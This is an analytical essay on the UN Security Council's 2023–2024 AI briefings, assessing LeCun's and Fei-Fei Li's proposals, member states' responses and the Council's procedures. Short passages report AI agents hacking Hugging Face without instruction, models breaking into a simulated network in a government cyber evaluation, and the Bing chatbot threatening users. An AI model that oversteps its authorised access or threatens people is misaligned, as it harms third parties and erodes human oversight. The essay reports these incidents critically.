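His doubts about language models' grasp of the physical world have held up better. He says language models can pass a bar exam, but nobody has a reliable domestic robot. AMI Labs, the company he now chairs, is trying to build world models, which predict what will happen in the physical world, including the results of the system's own actions. Dina (2026) reports in *A toddler beats ChatGPT* that he left Meta to do this and considers large language models a dead end. Cadot (2026) reports in *Yann LeCun tient peut-être la preuve que la taille d'un LLM* that he and Randall Balestriero claimed in an October 2026 study that a small model with suitable data can form a better picture of the world than a language model 660 times larger. At the end of November he said that training on text alone would never produce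 human-level intelligence, as the Chinese technology site IT之家 reported.

He may be right that the next advance requires a different design, although he now has a company that would profit from it. Meanwhile, existing models are getting better at physical tasks. In Artificial Analysis's *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), the best general-purpose model completed its task in 61 of 100 attempts with a simulated robot. That success rate is too low for housework, but higher than one would expect from a system with no grasp of the physical world.

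### Existential risk and the comparison with search engines

A year and a half after Zeng warned the Council about extinction, LeCun said there was no evidence that "current forms of AI present any existential risk". This was reasonable as a statement about the chatbots of 2024, and many people who fear AI would accept it. Tom's Hardware's *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'* reports Anthropic safety researcher Evan Hubinger's estimate for the next ten years, but Hubinger considers today's models low-risk. He disagrees with LeCun mostly about future systems.

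LeCun has since extended his claim to future AI. In October 2026 he told Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, that he was not worried "at all" about AI wiping out humanity. A few days later in Seoul, he called an AI takeover science fiction, according to the Korean news site iNews24. He argued that AI improves gradually and in many fields, so no system will suddenly appear with superhuman powers and rule over people. Gradual progress would give people more time to notice a problem but would not guarantee that they solved it.

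He also told the Council that AI was not a significantly greater threat than search engines and textbooks. This claim is easier to test, and it is false for recent systems. In the UK AI Security Institute's virus experiment, people with AI did much better than people who had only the internet, including search engines. According to Richardson (2026), in *UN Open Source Week 2026 Part 1*, LeCun answers that obtaining a recipe is not the same as building a weapon. That is a fair point about biology, where a novice still needs materials and laboratory skill.

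It is a poor answer for cyberattacks, because an AI agent can carry out an attack, not just explain it. In December 2026 the UK institute reported that two OpenAI models had broken into its hardest simulated company network in every completed run. A run with the newer model typically cost $168, according to the institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). The models had their safeguards switched off, faced no active defenders and received some extra access by mistake, so a real company might have stopped them. LeCun also expects defensive uses of AI to keep pace with offensive ones. That may be true for large companies, but hospitals and small governments will probably be slower to repair their systems than criminals are to attack them.

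### Fears of disinformation

LeCun said that predictions of a flood of AI-generated disinformation had "clearly been overblown". Earlier that month, Meta had reported that AI content on elections, politics and social topics made up less than 1% of the misinformation that fact-checkers rated around the year's major elections. The figure came from his employer and left out anything fact-checkers missed, but it was hard to reconcile with the predicted flood.

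Later research suggests that the greater danger may lie in persuasion. In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had nearly 77,000 people in Britain discuss political issues with chatbots. Training a model to persuade made it up to 51% more persuasive. Methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make their statements less accurate. However, people in an experiment have agreed to talk to a chatbot about politics, and getting voters' attention in ordinary life is much harder.

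Actual campaigns have had mixed results. The Record's *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (2026) describes Russian operators who used the chatbot to fake leaked documents. Some of their claims spread so widely that officials denied them. Iranian operators' AI-written comments on social media seem to have attracted little attention. LeCun was therefore largely right about the scale of the problem in 2024, and public information has still not collapsed. But OpenAI stopped these operators by closing their accounts, which nobody could have done if the operators had been running an open-weight model on their own computers.

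### Superintelligence that stays under control

LeCun had no doubt that AI would one day surpass human intellectual abilities. The systems that did so would be very different from those of 2024, he said, and would understand the physical world, remember, reason and plan. The timing of his forecast is unclear because two records punctuate it differently. In the official record, he says that "probably over the next decade or two" such systems will obey people and remain under their control, which sounds as if control might then end. An automatic transcript from the United Nations ends the sentence after "decade or two", so the phrase refers to when superintelligence will arrive. This reading makes more sense because he had just said that superintelligence would not arrive tomorrow. It also fits his statement in June 2026 that human-level intelligence would take much longer than two or three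 years.

LeCun expected developers to control AI with guardrails that would shape its behaviour as "inviolable laws" would shape a human's. People do break laws, so this control depends on the guardrails being inviolable, and he did not tell the Council how developers would achieve that.

Current systems do not have such guardrails. By mid-October 2026 OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). In July its agents hacked Hugging Face without anyone telling them to. LeCun told Forlini that he had "zero concerns" about such incidents, which he called "totally preventable". He thought the agents had done what people asked, and that the closed test environments meant to contain them were "leaky and horribly designed".

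He is probably right that better containment would have prevented many of these cases. But an agent that breaks into another company's systems to complete its task is a good example of what people mean by losing control, even if it never disobeys an order. LeCun could reply that these agents rely on language models, which he does not expect to lead to superintelligence. In that case the incidents do not refute his forecast, but there is no evidence for it either, because nobody has built the systems he has in mind.

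In Seoul, LeCun said that with proper safety standards, developing AI would be safer than building jet aircraft, according to iNews24. Aviation became safe partly because regulators certify each design before it carries passengers and can ground it after an accident. LeCun has not asked for regulators to have such powers over AI, and no regulator could withdraw an open-weight model from use once people had downloaded it.

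## Fei-Fei Li in December 2024: public investment and shared research

Li spoke directly after LeCun and shared much of his enthusiasm. She described robots that find their way through disaster zones and medical imaging that improves care, both close to her own research. She also warned that people could misuse the same abilities, so she wanted governments to take a leading role. According to the UN Security Council's verbatim record, she recommended that governments invest heavily in AI research, jointly set up a research institute and base their policies on evidence. She urged the Council "to act with urgency and unity", but her recommendations were for governments in general.

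### Computers and data for public research

Li said that training advanced AI took so much computing power and data that much of the innovation was left to a few very large companies and a few countries. She considered the companies' perspective necessary but too narrow, and thought that a well-funded public sector would spread the benefits of AI more widely and serve the public interest. A university might, for example, study a rare disease or a language with few speakers, even though a company would make little profit from either.

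She called for a "moonshot mentality", by which she meant ambitious public investment instead of small reforms. She wanted governments to fund basic research, education and international collaboration, and to invest in AI as well as regulate it. Clark had also begun with the concentration of computers and data in private hands. He wanted governments to test what companies built, whereas Li wanted them to help other people build and study AI.

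Public research would not by itself reduce the companies' market power, because a professor with free computing time does not compete with OpenAI for customers. But it would give governments access to experts who understand large models and do not work for the firms that sell them. Clark's testing proposal also depends on such experts, so the two remedies complement each other.

### What became of the American research resource

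Li's model was the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), an American programme that gives researchers access to computers, data and AI models contributed by government agencies and companies. The National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds much of the country's basic research, launched a pilot in January 2024 under an executive order by President Biden. Trump rescinded the order a year later, but the pilot continued, FedScoop reported.

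The pilot was due to expire in January 2026, according to Government Executive (2026), but the NSF is making it a permanent part of its research infrastructure. Bruch (2026) reports in *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem* that the agency awarded the San Diego Supercomputer Center $35 million over five years to run an operations centre for the programme. In its first two and a half years, the pilot connected about 900 research teams and educators in all fifty states with AI resources.

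That is a good result for a pilot, but the project is far smaller than a moonshot. In the mid-1960s, NASA received more than 4% of the American federal budget. The new award is $7 million a year. Russia's ambassador told the December 2024 meeting that four American technology companies planned to put about $250 billion into AI infrastructure by 2025. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because the $35 million covers only coordination and support, and the computers come from elsewhere. Even so, a resource that hundreds of teams share is much better suited to studying AI models than to training one that rivals the best.

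Some of the computers also come from the companies whose dominance worried Li. NVIDIA, OpenAI and Microsoft are among the pilot's partners. Their contributions make the programme much cheaper for taxpayers but leave public research partly dependent on private companies. A company could withdraw its support, or researchers might hesitate to criticise it.

A law could make the programme more secure. On 29 April 2026, senators from both parties reintroduced the CREATE AI Act, which would formally establish the resource. A supporter of the bill argues in a statement from the Office of Senator Todd Young (2026), much as Li did, that a few large companies should not be the only ones shaping AI research. The bill would also provide curated data sets, training tools and places to test AI, according to FedScoop. As of June, AIP's bill tracker, *CREATE AI Act of 2026* (2026), listed no action since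 the bill's introduction. Until Congress passes such a law, the programme depends heavily on the priorities of the NSF and the White House.

Li had asked governments to extend the American model to the whole world so that no country fell behind. The NSF instead presents the operations centre as a contribution to American leadership in science and technology, and Bruch reports that it supports the Genesis Mission, a White House programme to speed up scientific discovery with AI. The European Union probably comes closer to Li's idea of sharing across borders, because it and its member states jointly pay for supercomputers. In December 2024 their programme chose the first sites for "AI factories", which offer computing power to researchers and startups. But a scientist in Mozambique has little claim to either programme's resources.

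### A research institute for which countries?

Li's proposed institute would be a network of research hubs where countries pooled money and expertise. It would do technical work and "set global norms" for responsible AI. She also wanted poorer countries to have fair access to AI tools, training and infrastructure, and called this a matter of global stability as well as fairness.

Li did not tell the Council who would pay for the institute or run it. Her published text of the briefing, *Artificial Intelligence and the Maintenance of International Peace and Security* (2024), links to a blueprint that Stanford colleagues wrote in May 2022. That blueprint, *Enhancing International Cooperation in AI Research* by Zhang, Lawrence and colleagues, proposed a laboratory at an American university, possibly with satellite centres. The NSF would take the lead, in coordination with the State Department.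 Member governments would share the costs and negotiate a founding agreement covering the institute's values, research agenda and security.

Zhang and colleagues argue that some research is too expensive or difficult for one country alone. They point to the observatories that detect gravitational waves, where more than 1,000 scientists from 18 countries have collaborated. Observations of two colliding neutron stars helped explain where heavy elements such as gold come from. They also cite an analysis of papers from 2010 to 2019, in which those with authors from several countries were more often highly cited. This is weak evidence that collaboration improves research, because the best scientists also find it easiest to attract foreign partners.

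Gravitational waves have almost no commercial or military use, but a better way to train AI may have both, so governments would be reluctant to share their most valuable results. Research on risks should be easier to share, since most countries benefit when somebody discovers a dangerous flaw. Kevin Frazier, a law professor, argued in 2024 that an international research body would have the best chance of detecting AI's risks.

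The Stanford blueprint reserves the institute for the United States and "like-minded allies and partners". Its aims include reinforcing American leadership and countering authoritarian governments' use of AI for surveillance and censorship. Of the Security Council's other permanent members, Britain and France could join on those terms, but China and Russia could not. Li did not repeat the words "like-minded" to the Council, but she said that the institute's norms should be "rooted in democratic values". Later in the meeting, China's ambassador objected to "discriminatory barriers based on ideological differences". He was not answering Li, but he would presumably have said the same of the blueprint.

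Democracies can run a laboratory of their own, and might trust each other enough to share more in it. But Li wanted its norms to be global, and China is unlikely to adopt rules from an institute that excludes it.

The founding agreement could leave out political values. China, Russia and the United States all belong to ITER, an experimental fusion reactor in France, though they disagree about how to govern a country. The agreement could instead use language that all three have already accepted. The General Assembly's first resolution on AI supports AI systems that respect human rights, and no country called for a vote on it. But a text that China and Russia accept would probably do little to restrain the surveillance that the blueprint was meant to counter. It might work better to have two institutions, a narrow programme of safety research open to everyone and a closer partnership among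 democracies.

More recent proposals seek leadership from beyond Washington. In November 2025, Popa-Fabre, Prud'homme and colleagues, in *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development*, were still arguing for a joint research partnership, this time among what they call "AI bridge powers". They think it could build frontier models and that its members need it to protect their sovereignty. Taylor and Tan, in *Public AI is the new multilateralism*, recommend that middle powers start more modestly, with problems for which good data and technology already exist and where citizens would see the benefits.

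Two existing networks do part of what Li described. The international network of AI safety institutes works on shared testing methods, a form of norm-setting, but each institute has its own staff and budget. Project Tapestry trains models across borders, but its nonprofit organisers cannot set norms for governments.

### How much evidence a policy needs

Li's third recommendation, which sounds the least controversial, was a global research agenda on AI's risks. She told the Council that researchers had identified risks such as biased algorithms, disinformation and the misuse of autonomous systems, but still knew too little about their scale and impact. The advice is sound, because a government that misjudges a risk may burden harmless products while missing the dangerous ones. But she did not say what governments should do while they wait for the research.

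A government risks less by waiting to act when it can correct the harm afterwards. If a hiring program turns out to discriminate, an employer can stop using it and compensate the applicants, but there is no comparable remedy for an epidemic that someone started with the help of AI.

Two months after Li's briefing, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) warned in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* that demanding too much evidence could delay the rules that would produce it. They did not discuss her speech, but they criticised an earlier article in which she and sixteen others had said that risks should meet "a high evidentiary standard" before policymakers made major policy commitments.

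Casper and colleagues argue that the available evidence is biased. Companies decide what to disclose. Microsoft, for example, never published a report on why its Bing chatbot threatened users in 2023. Researchers also tend to neglect effects that are hard to measure. A good safety record can also mislead: the space shuttle Challenger completed nine missions before it exploded on the tenth.

Casper and colleagues base their solution on a distinction between substantive rules, which limit what developers may do with AI, and process rules, which govern how they go about it. In the food industry, a ban on an ingredient is a substantive rule, and a requirement to print nutrition facts is a process rule. They accept that ignorance can be a good reason to postpone a ban, but think it is a reason to introduce process rules sooner. They list fifteen measures that would produce evidence, including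 frontier model registration, independent risk assessments and incident reporting. By their count, a government AI institute was the only one the United States had put in place by February 2025.

This seems to me the right answer to most of the dispute. A government does not need to know how likely a disaster is before it asks developers to report near misses. Casper and colleagues dismiss the burden of reporting a little too quickly, because paperwork that is trivial for Google may be hard for a small company. Rules that apply only to the largest models would avoid most of that problem.

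They also complained that five of the article's seventeen authors had not disclosed their ties to companies. One of the five was Li, who co-founded World Labs, a start-up working on spatial intelligence, the technology for understanding three-dimensional space that she described to the Council. Her published briefing lists her academic positions and says that she spoke in an individual capacity, but does not mention the company. She and her co-authors disclosed such ties in a follow-up article in July 2025. World Labs had no obvious stake in a public research institute, but it could have benefited from a high bar for regulation, so her third recommendation deserves the same caution as the advice of Clark and LeCun.

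In February 2025, before an AI summit in Paris, Li said that policy should rest on "science, not science fiction" and avoid "the distraction of far-fetched scenarios", according to Kowatek's *AI policy must be based on ‘science, not science fiction’*. She stressed that chatbots have no intentions, free will or consciousness. Her Stanford colleague Rob Reich agreed that conscious AI was science fiction, but in Stanford HAI's *AI Action Summit in Paris Highlights A Shifting Policy Landscape* (2025) he called it dangerously short-sighted to dismiss safety concerns for the sake of faster development.

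Li's later work gives a better reply to the critics. In September 2024, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a bill on the safety of frontier AI and asked Li and two other scholars to lead a report on how the state should govern the technology. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) published the result, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, in June 2025. They count predictions, simulations and historical comparisons as evidence, along with harm that has already happened. They point out that nobody needs to watch a nuclear weapon explode to predict that it would do great damage.

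Their history of the internet shows how waiting can do harm. Researchers had warned for years about its weak security. Then, in 1988, a student released a self-copying program that he could not stop, and within a day it compromised 5% to 10% of all connected machines. Governments mostly responded to individual incidents, and by the time the internet became a commercial network, its insecure design was very hard to change. Oil companies, by contrast, had good forecasts that the public did not hear about. ExxonMobil's own researchers had modelled global warming quite accurately while the company publicly called such projections uncertain.

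Bommasani and colleagues conclude that the chance to regulate AI well may not last. They are unsure whether those who fear the most extreme risks are right, but say that inaction would be extremely harmful if those fears are correct. They recommend more disclosure of companies' safety practices, outside evaluation of models, legal protection for whistleblowers, and a system for reporting harm after a model's release. Casper and colleagues had proposed very similar measures four months earlier.

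The California report also covers risks that Li had not named at the UN. It finds growing evidence that AI could help novices with biological and other weapons, and that people could lose control of it. The report is a collective work and may not match her own views exactly, but it is hard to reconcile with a policy of waiting for proof.

It leaves open how much evidence would justify a ban or a delayed release. It suggests looking at marginal risk, the danger that AI adds to that of existing technology such as search engines. LeCun had made the same comparison to play down the threat, but the size of the added risk depends on what tests find and can change with every new model. Even a small increase in the risk of an epidemic could be unacceptable.

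The report that Bommasani and Singer took the lead in writing helped shape SB 53, a California law from September 2025. The law requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents, and it protects whistleblowers. It also provides for a consortium to plan CalCompute, a public computing cluster for AI research.

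## How member states answered in December 2024

All fifteen members spoke after Li, beginning with Antony Blinken, the American secretary of state, who chaired the meeting. Ecuador and Mozambique had sent their foreign ministers. As in 2023, members were also responding to Guterres, who asked for less this time. His advisory board had not recommended a powerful new AI agency for the moment, as Security Council Report noted. Guterres instead urged governments to move quickly on two smaller bodies, a scientific panel and a dialogue on governing AI. Governments had agreed to both that September in the Global Digital Compact, which covers digital technology and AI. Twelve members mentioned the Compact, all favourably.

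### What members wanted from the Council

Blinken made the most far-reaching request, that the Council eventually enforce international norms on AI. No other speaker in the Council's verbatim record mentioned enforcement. But the rules he praised were mostly voluntary, such as safety commitments by American companies and guidelines on military AI that nearly 60 governments had accepted. The Council could hardly punish a state for breaking a guideline that did not bind it, and the United States or China could veto any attempt.

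Seven other members proposed tasks for the Council, and most of them wanted it to build AI into its existing work. France suggested that the Council take account of AI when discussing peacekeeping and use it to check whether states were obeying sanctions. Japan wanted the Council to consider systematically how science and technology affect peace. Switzerland agreed, citing a presidential statement it had drafted in October, and also wanted the Council to express its own view on how to govern AI. Switzerland had built a tool with DiploFoundation, an organisation in Geneva, to analyse data from ten Council meetings.

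Slovenia proposed dealing with the risks of AI under the Council's existing mandates, both for particular conflicts and for broader themes. Sierra Leone's ambassador, Michael Imran Kanu, recalled that his country, together with Slovenia and Switzerland, had urged the Council to seek expert advice and work with research institutions. He thought AI could warn of a conflict by detecting troop movements or disruptions to trade.

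This approach is practical because it needs no new institution. When the Council renews a peacekeeping mandate, for example, it can add an instruction about AI-generated disinformation. But the approach works only for dangers that arise in a conflict or theme the Council is already handling. It would not cover an AI-assisted biological attack in a peaceful country, at least until the attack had happened.

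Guyana and Mozambique were less specific. Mozambique's foreign minister, Verónica Macamo Dlhovo, said the Council had a "crucial role" in making AI a force for peace. Guyana's ambassador, Carolyn Rodrigues-Birkett, asked the Council to consider how it could advance existing recommendations, "including those proposed at today's meeting". She was the only speaker who asked it to act on what it had just heard. She did not say which recommendations she meant, and the ones she discussed came from Guterres's advisory board.

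Algeria, Britain, China, Ecuador, Malta and South Korea did not assign the Council a particular task. The American concept note probably contributed to this, because none of its known questions was about the Council. South Korea, at least, was not opposed to a role for the Council, since it convened another debate there nine months later.

Only Russia rejected the Council as a forum for discussing AI. Its ambassador, Vassily Nebenzia, said that AI was a global issue and that it would be wrong to limit the discussion to the Council, though nobody had proposed doing so. He preferred to discuss autonomous weapons in the Geneva talks, but acknowledged that those talks had not even settled basic terminology. He also considered it premature to discuss rules of responsible behaviour for weapons that use AI. Security Council Report had expected several members to warn against treating AI mainly as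 a security matter, but Brazil and Ghana, which had made that case in 2023, were no longer on the Council.

### Complaints about American power

Nebenzia said he found the American concept note "quite entertaining". He took it to mean that Washington wanted an international system for governing AI that would exempt some industries or states. None of the four questions that Security Council Report published contains such an exemption, so he seems to have been judging American intentions by past behaviour. He said the United States had helped create the world trading system and then blocked the World Trade Organization's work, and had promoted climate action while extracting more oil and gas.

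He also said that eight days earlier the US Commerce Department had blacklisted four more Russian technology companies, including NtechLab, which specialises in facial recognition. He contrasted this with the General Assembly's first resolution on AI, an American initiative that supported a fair and non-discriminatory business environment.

The general complaint has some merit, because a country that decides who may buy advanced technology is not neutral when it writes rules for everyone. But NtechLab is a poor example, because a government can favour open trade and still refuse to deal with a company whose products might help repressive governments. Blinken had just told the Council that such governments were using AI-enabled surveillance against journalists and dissidents. Nebenzia did not say why the United States had listed the company, or mention the war in Ukraine, which had led to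 most Western sanctions on Russia.

China's ambassador, Fu Cong, made a related complaint without naming the United States. He opposed "small cliques" that target certain countries and "small enclaves with high walls". The second phrase was evidently a reference to "small yard, high fence", the Biden administration's description of its controls on sensitive technology. Fu said that AI was not a cake for a small group to divide, and he wanted the UN to become the main channel for governing it.

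Algeria's ambassador, Amar Bendjama, called the gap between countries with and without advanced AI a matter of "sovereignty itself". He did not explain why, but a foreign company that supplies a government with AI for defending networks or analysing intelligence might see how the government uses it, and could cut off access. Bendjama wanted developing countries to be "equal architects" of international arrangements for AI security, and to receive training, digital infrastructure and help writing national strategies.

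Guyana and Sierra Leone supported a global AI fund, which Guterres's advisory board had recommended. Britain said it had given £58 million for AI research in six African countries, and Russia promised technical assistance and joint projects. Members therefore agreed that poorer countries needed help, but disagreed about what was holding those countries back. China and Russia stressed barriers that richer countries had put up, while Guyana, Mozambique and Sierra Leone spoke mainly of a lack of money, skills and infrastructure.

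### Military AI and loss of control

Algeria, Ecuador and Mozambique wanted binding rules on military uses of AI. Algeria's Bendjama asked for a framework to prevent uses that violate international law. He said that a draft UN convention against cybercrime, which a committee with an Algerian chair had negotiated that year, proved such agreements were possible. The precedent is encouraging but imperfect, because governments were agreeing to cooperate against criminals, while a treaty on military AI would restrict their own armed forces.

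Ecuador's foreign minister, Gabriela Sommerfeld, called for binding rules on autonomous weapons. She also said that geopolitical conflict should not prevent the eventual creation of an international regulator for "the physical products that make up artificial intelligence", presumably meaning hardware such as advanced chips. She did not develop the idea, and nobody else at the meeting discussed what such a regulator might inspect.

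France, Japan and Malta continued to rely on the Geneva talks. South Korea promoted the non-binding principles that governments had adopted at a September summit in Seoul on the responsible military use of AI.

Slovenia's representative, Ondina Blokar Drobič, gave the most concrete example at the meeting. She cited reports that AI was helping to identify targets in densely populated parts of Gaza and that many civilians had died as a result. She said the risks were therefore "not speculative or distant", but did not name Israel. The example fits her proposal to handle AI under existing mandates, because Gaza was already on the Council's agenda. It also shows the proposal's limits, since the United States had vetoed a resolution demanding a ceasefire there a month earlier.

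Rodrigues-Birkett said that civilians in the Middle East had reportedly been monitored, and sometimes attacked, with drones. *Security Council Debates Use of Artificial Intelligence in Conflicts*, a United Nations press summary, reports that she referred to the Occupied Palestinian Territory, but the verbatim record does not.

South Korea's ambassador, Joonkook Hwang, came closest to sharing Zeng's fears. He said that AI could threaten peace if people abused it, but also if it escaped human control. Many of the remedies members discussed, such as condemning malicious use or keeping AI from terrorists, were aimed at people with bad intentions and would do little about a system that nobody could stop. Hwang proposed "borderless cooperation" but did not define it.

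### The ten members that spoke twice

Ten states answered both pairs of briefers. The table compares their December 2024 speeches with those in the UN Security Council's record of July 2023.

| Member | What stayed the same | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| China | Opposed exclusive clubs and technology barriers | Dropped its suggestion of Council studies and its "pause button"; affirmed human control of nuclear weapons |
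| Ecuador | Wanted binding rules on autonomous weapons | Raised a possible regulator for AI hardware; gave the Council no task |
| France | Supported the Geneva talks and warned of disinformation | Asked the Council to take AI into account in its work |
| Japan | Supported the Geneva talks | Moved from using AI in the Council's own decisions to studying the effects of technology |
| Malta | Stressed ethics and human rights | Asked for "adequate regulation" of autonomous weapons instead of a ban; gave the Council no task |
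| Mozambique | Wanted help for developing countries | Replaced its conditional treaty on AI with binding standards for AI in war |
| Russia | Objected to the Council as a forum | Gave new reasons for the objection |
| Switzerland | Wanted the Council to anticipate risks | Did not repeat its call for prohibitions on autonomous weapons |
| United Kingdom | Favoured international summits and was optimistic about AI | Replaced its four principles with peacekeeping and aid for research |
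| United States | Promoted voluntary rules for military AI | Moved from discussing responses to misuse to enforcing norms |

Only Malta sent the same speaker to both meetings, so some of the differences may come from drafting. A government may also still hold a position that its minister left out of a five-minute speech. However, seven of the ten members gave the Council a role in 2023, and only five did in 2024.

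Mozambique's position changed most. In 2023 it considered a treaty on AI crucial if credible evidence of an existential risk emerged. In December 2024 Dlhovo did not repeat that condition or say whether such evidence had emerged. She asked for legally binding standards on the use of AI in armed conflicts, and said AI was developing so fast that it was urgent to govern it before it caused harm. Her proposal was narrower than the earlier one, but states could start negotiating it without first agreeing on how likely a catastrophe is.

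Russia again objected to the Council taking up AI, but for a different reason. In 2023 its deputy ambassador had doubted that AI had much connection with threats to peace. In December 2024 Nebenzia argued instead that other UN bodies had already taken responsibility for the subject. He also described growing technological inequality as one of the main threats associated with AI, including threats to international peace and security. That amounts to accepting the connection his colleague had doubted, and leaves jurisdiction as Russia's only objection.

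The shift was clearer on nuclear weapons. None of the five permanent members had taken up the principle of human control in July 2023. In December 2024, Blinken and Fu both cited their presidents' pledge from a month earlier. Britain, France and Russia did not mention it.

Britain's speech differed a good deal in content from the one James Cleverly had given seventeen months earlier, but it ended in nearly the same words. Kariuki closed *AI presents significant opportunities to support international peace and security* by saying that governments must "seize the opportunities and grasp the challenges of AI", and do so "decisively and optimistically".

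### What members took from LeCun and Li

Nine members named LeCun and Li, compared with seven that had named Clark and Zeng in 2023. Mozambique did not refer to LeCun or Li at all. Switzerland had credited both Clark and Zeng with particular arguments, but nobody did this for LeCun or Li. Kanu came closest when he said that "our briefers" and other members had noted the immense promise of AI. After Li spoke, nobody mentioned open-source models again or referred to her research institute.

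Since no member credited any of their proposals, the next table lists only similarities.

| Point made by a briefer | Members who said something similar |
|---|---|
| Foundation models should be free and open source (LeCun) | Russia, in part |
| AI should represent all cultures (LeCun) | Russia |
| Countries should train a shared model (LeCun) | None |
| A few companies should not control people's information (LeCun) | Ecuador, France, Malta and Sierra Leone, on concentrated power in general |
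| Current AI poses no existential risk (LeCun) | None |
| Governments should invest heavily in public AI research (Li) | Mozambique and the United Kingdom, in part |
| Countries should create a joint research institute (Li) | None |
| Poorer countries need fair access to AI (Li) | Twelve members |
| Policy should rest on research (Li) | Ecuador and Sierra Leone |

The agreement on fair access is weak evidence of Li's influence, because the General Assembly had already adopted two resolutions that addressed the digital divide. Russia's agreement with LeCun was also partly in wording only. Nebenzia wanted algorithms to be "understandable, open and unbiased" and to respect the traditions of each civilisation, but he did not say that anyone should be free to download and change a model.

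Several members had good reason to discuss LeCun's proposal. Bendjama worried about sovereignty, which an open model protects better than a foreign company's service. Fu objected to technology barriers, which are much harder to maintain around a model that anyone can download. Either could have welcomed the idea or explained why open models would not help countries that lack the chips to run them.

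Member states also did not comment on LeCun's statement that there was no evidence of existential risk from current AI, though Mozambique had once made its support for a treaty conditional on such evidence. Blokar Drobič said, attributing the view to Guterres, that AI was both the greatest opportunity and "an existential threat", but she did not mention that one of the briefers had just disagreed.

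Some ideas from 2023 got a better response in December 2024, although Clark and Zeng were absent. Clark had received almost no response when he asked governments to develop ways of testing AI. This time, Blinken described a network of government institutes that was creating shared benchmarks, China called for systems of risk assessment and testing, and Malta referred to best practices for testing. Kanu wanted the Council to consult experts, an idea similar to Zeng's proposal for a working group. None of these speakers mentioned Clark or Zeng, and on testing they were mostly describing what governments had begun to do since 2023.

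### Why diplomats seldom answer briefers

The Council's procedures leave little room for a reply. Six days before the meeting, members adopted a revised guide to their working methods, the UN Security Council's *Note by the President of the Security Council* (2024). It defines a briefing as a meeting in which briefers speak and members may then make statements. Members draw lots for the speaking order, which the Secretariat adjusts for rank, and they should speak for five minutes or less. The guide also encourages them to send their texts to the Secretariat in advance to help interpreters and verbatim reporters. There is no set time for questions, and briefers do not normally get a second turn.

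Members had evidently prepared much of their December 2024 remarks before LeCun and Li spoke. The day before the meeting, Security Council Report correctly predicted that members would stress international law, help for developing countries, cooperation with companies and academics, and uses of AI in the UN's own work. Mozambique's delegation supplied its own English interpretation of Dlhovo's Portuguese speech. Malta's ambassador delivered two sentences, one on human judgement and one on transparency, twice in almost identical words, a repetition more likely to come from several people drafting a text than from responding to a briefer.

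Diplomats also speak for their governments. An ambassador who welcomed Li's institute might seem to promise money for it, and one who endorsed LeCun's open models would be taking a position on security, trade and regulation that several ministries might want to review. Praising the Global Digital Compact is much safer because the government has already approved it.

These constraints make replies difficult, but not impossible. In 2023, Switzerland's ambassador worked a line from Zeng's briefing into her speech under much the same format. Member states could have given a short acknowledgement, or promised to study a proposal, without committing themselves to much. Even this may have been less likely in 2024 because LeCun and Li addressed their main proposals to governments in general and said little about what the Council should do. But that cannot be the whole explanation, because Zeng had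 proposed a working group for the Council itself and received no answer either.

Moving the discussion behind closed doors might not help. The 2024 guide calls for fewer long prepared statements in informal consultations, where members may speak more than once and question each other. A 2012 note had the same aim, according to a speaker in the UN Security Council's debate on working methods that year. In May 2020 the British diplomat Roscoe complained in *Adapting Security Council working methods to be innovative and agile* that colleagues still read out prepared statements in closed meetings or refused to discuss next steps seriously.

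Five years later, Thompson (2025) made a similar criticism in *Statement by Shamala Kandiah Thompson, Executive Director, Security Council Report*. She told the Council that open meetings convey positions but do not allow the kind of interaction that produces solutions. She suggested making more use of closed Arria-formula meetings, where briefers from civil society might speak more frankly. In such a meeting, a diplomat could ask LeCun how anyone could withdraw a dangerous open model, and then press him on the answer. But the public would not hear the exchange, which is a loss when the briefer works for a company with an interest in the rules.

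According to *Protecting Participation*, by the NGO Working Group on Women, Peace and Security, twenty current and former Council members have committed to following up on recommendations from women who brief the Council on behalf of civil society. The commitment is voluntary and was not written for scientists, but a similar one could cover them. According to an automatic United Nations transcript, Nigeria has suggested tracking the proposals that states make in the annual debates on working methods, because otherwise nobody may check on them until the next debate.

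For technical subjects, the simplest improvement would be for briefers to send members their main proposals a week or two ahead. The 2024 guide already encourages advance summaries of complicated factual information, though only to prepare for informal consultations. If ambassadors had seen LeCun's and Li's proposals beforehand, they could have asked their science ministries whether a shared model or a joint institute was worth pursuing, and come to the meeting with permission to answer.

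## Whether the Security Council changed its own work

AI has not become a formal item on the Security Council's agenda, and the Council did not agree on any text at either of its meetings with AI researchers. But the Council discusses AI much more often than it did in 2023. In September 2026 it heard from the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic. In November an informal expert group on technology met for the first time, more than three years after Zeng suggested a working group on AI.

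### No agenda item of its own

AI does not return to the Security Council on a regular cycle. A conflict with its own agenda item normally does, whatever the presidency's interests, because the Secretary-General has to report on it at fixed intervals. The Council's record of December 2024 lists AI as a subheading under "Maintenance of international peace and security", and Security Council Report found in March 2026 that the Council had no dedicated item for any of the new technologies. Discussion of AI therefore depends on a member choosing it for its presidency or arranging an informal meeting.

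Members can still raise technology under an existing item when something goes wrong. In September 2024 the Council met on Lebanon after communication devices exploded there, killing civilians and injuring many other people. Lebanon said cyber operations had made the explosions possible. A year later Poland obtained an emergency briefing on reports that Russian drones had entered its airspace. Neither government needed an agenda item on technology, but both could cite an incident on their own territory. A government concerned only that an AI system was becoming more dangerous would have no such incident to cite.

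### Few agreed texts

By March 2026 the Council had adopted only one text on technology as a subject in its own right, according to Security Council Report. All fifteen members accepted the text, a presidential statement drafted by Switzerland, on 21 October 2024, two months before LeCun and Li spoke. It covers scientific developments in general. Members recognised that advances in different fields can combine to bring both promise and risk, and committed the Council to taking scientific advances into account more systematically.

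Switzerland was also the only member that had credited both Clark and Zeng with particular arguments in 2023, so their briefing may have encouraged it a little, though there is no direct evidence of this. The statement's practical effect seems small. Almost two years later, the NYU Center on International Cooperation found that the Council still had no systematic way to draw on the AI expertise that other parts of the UN were building up.

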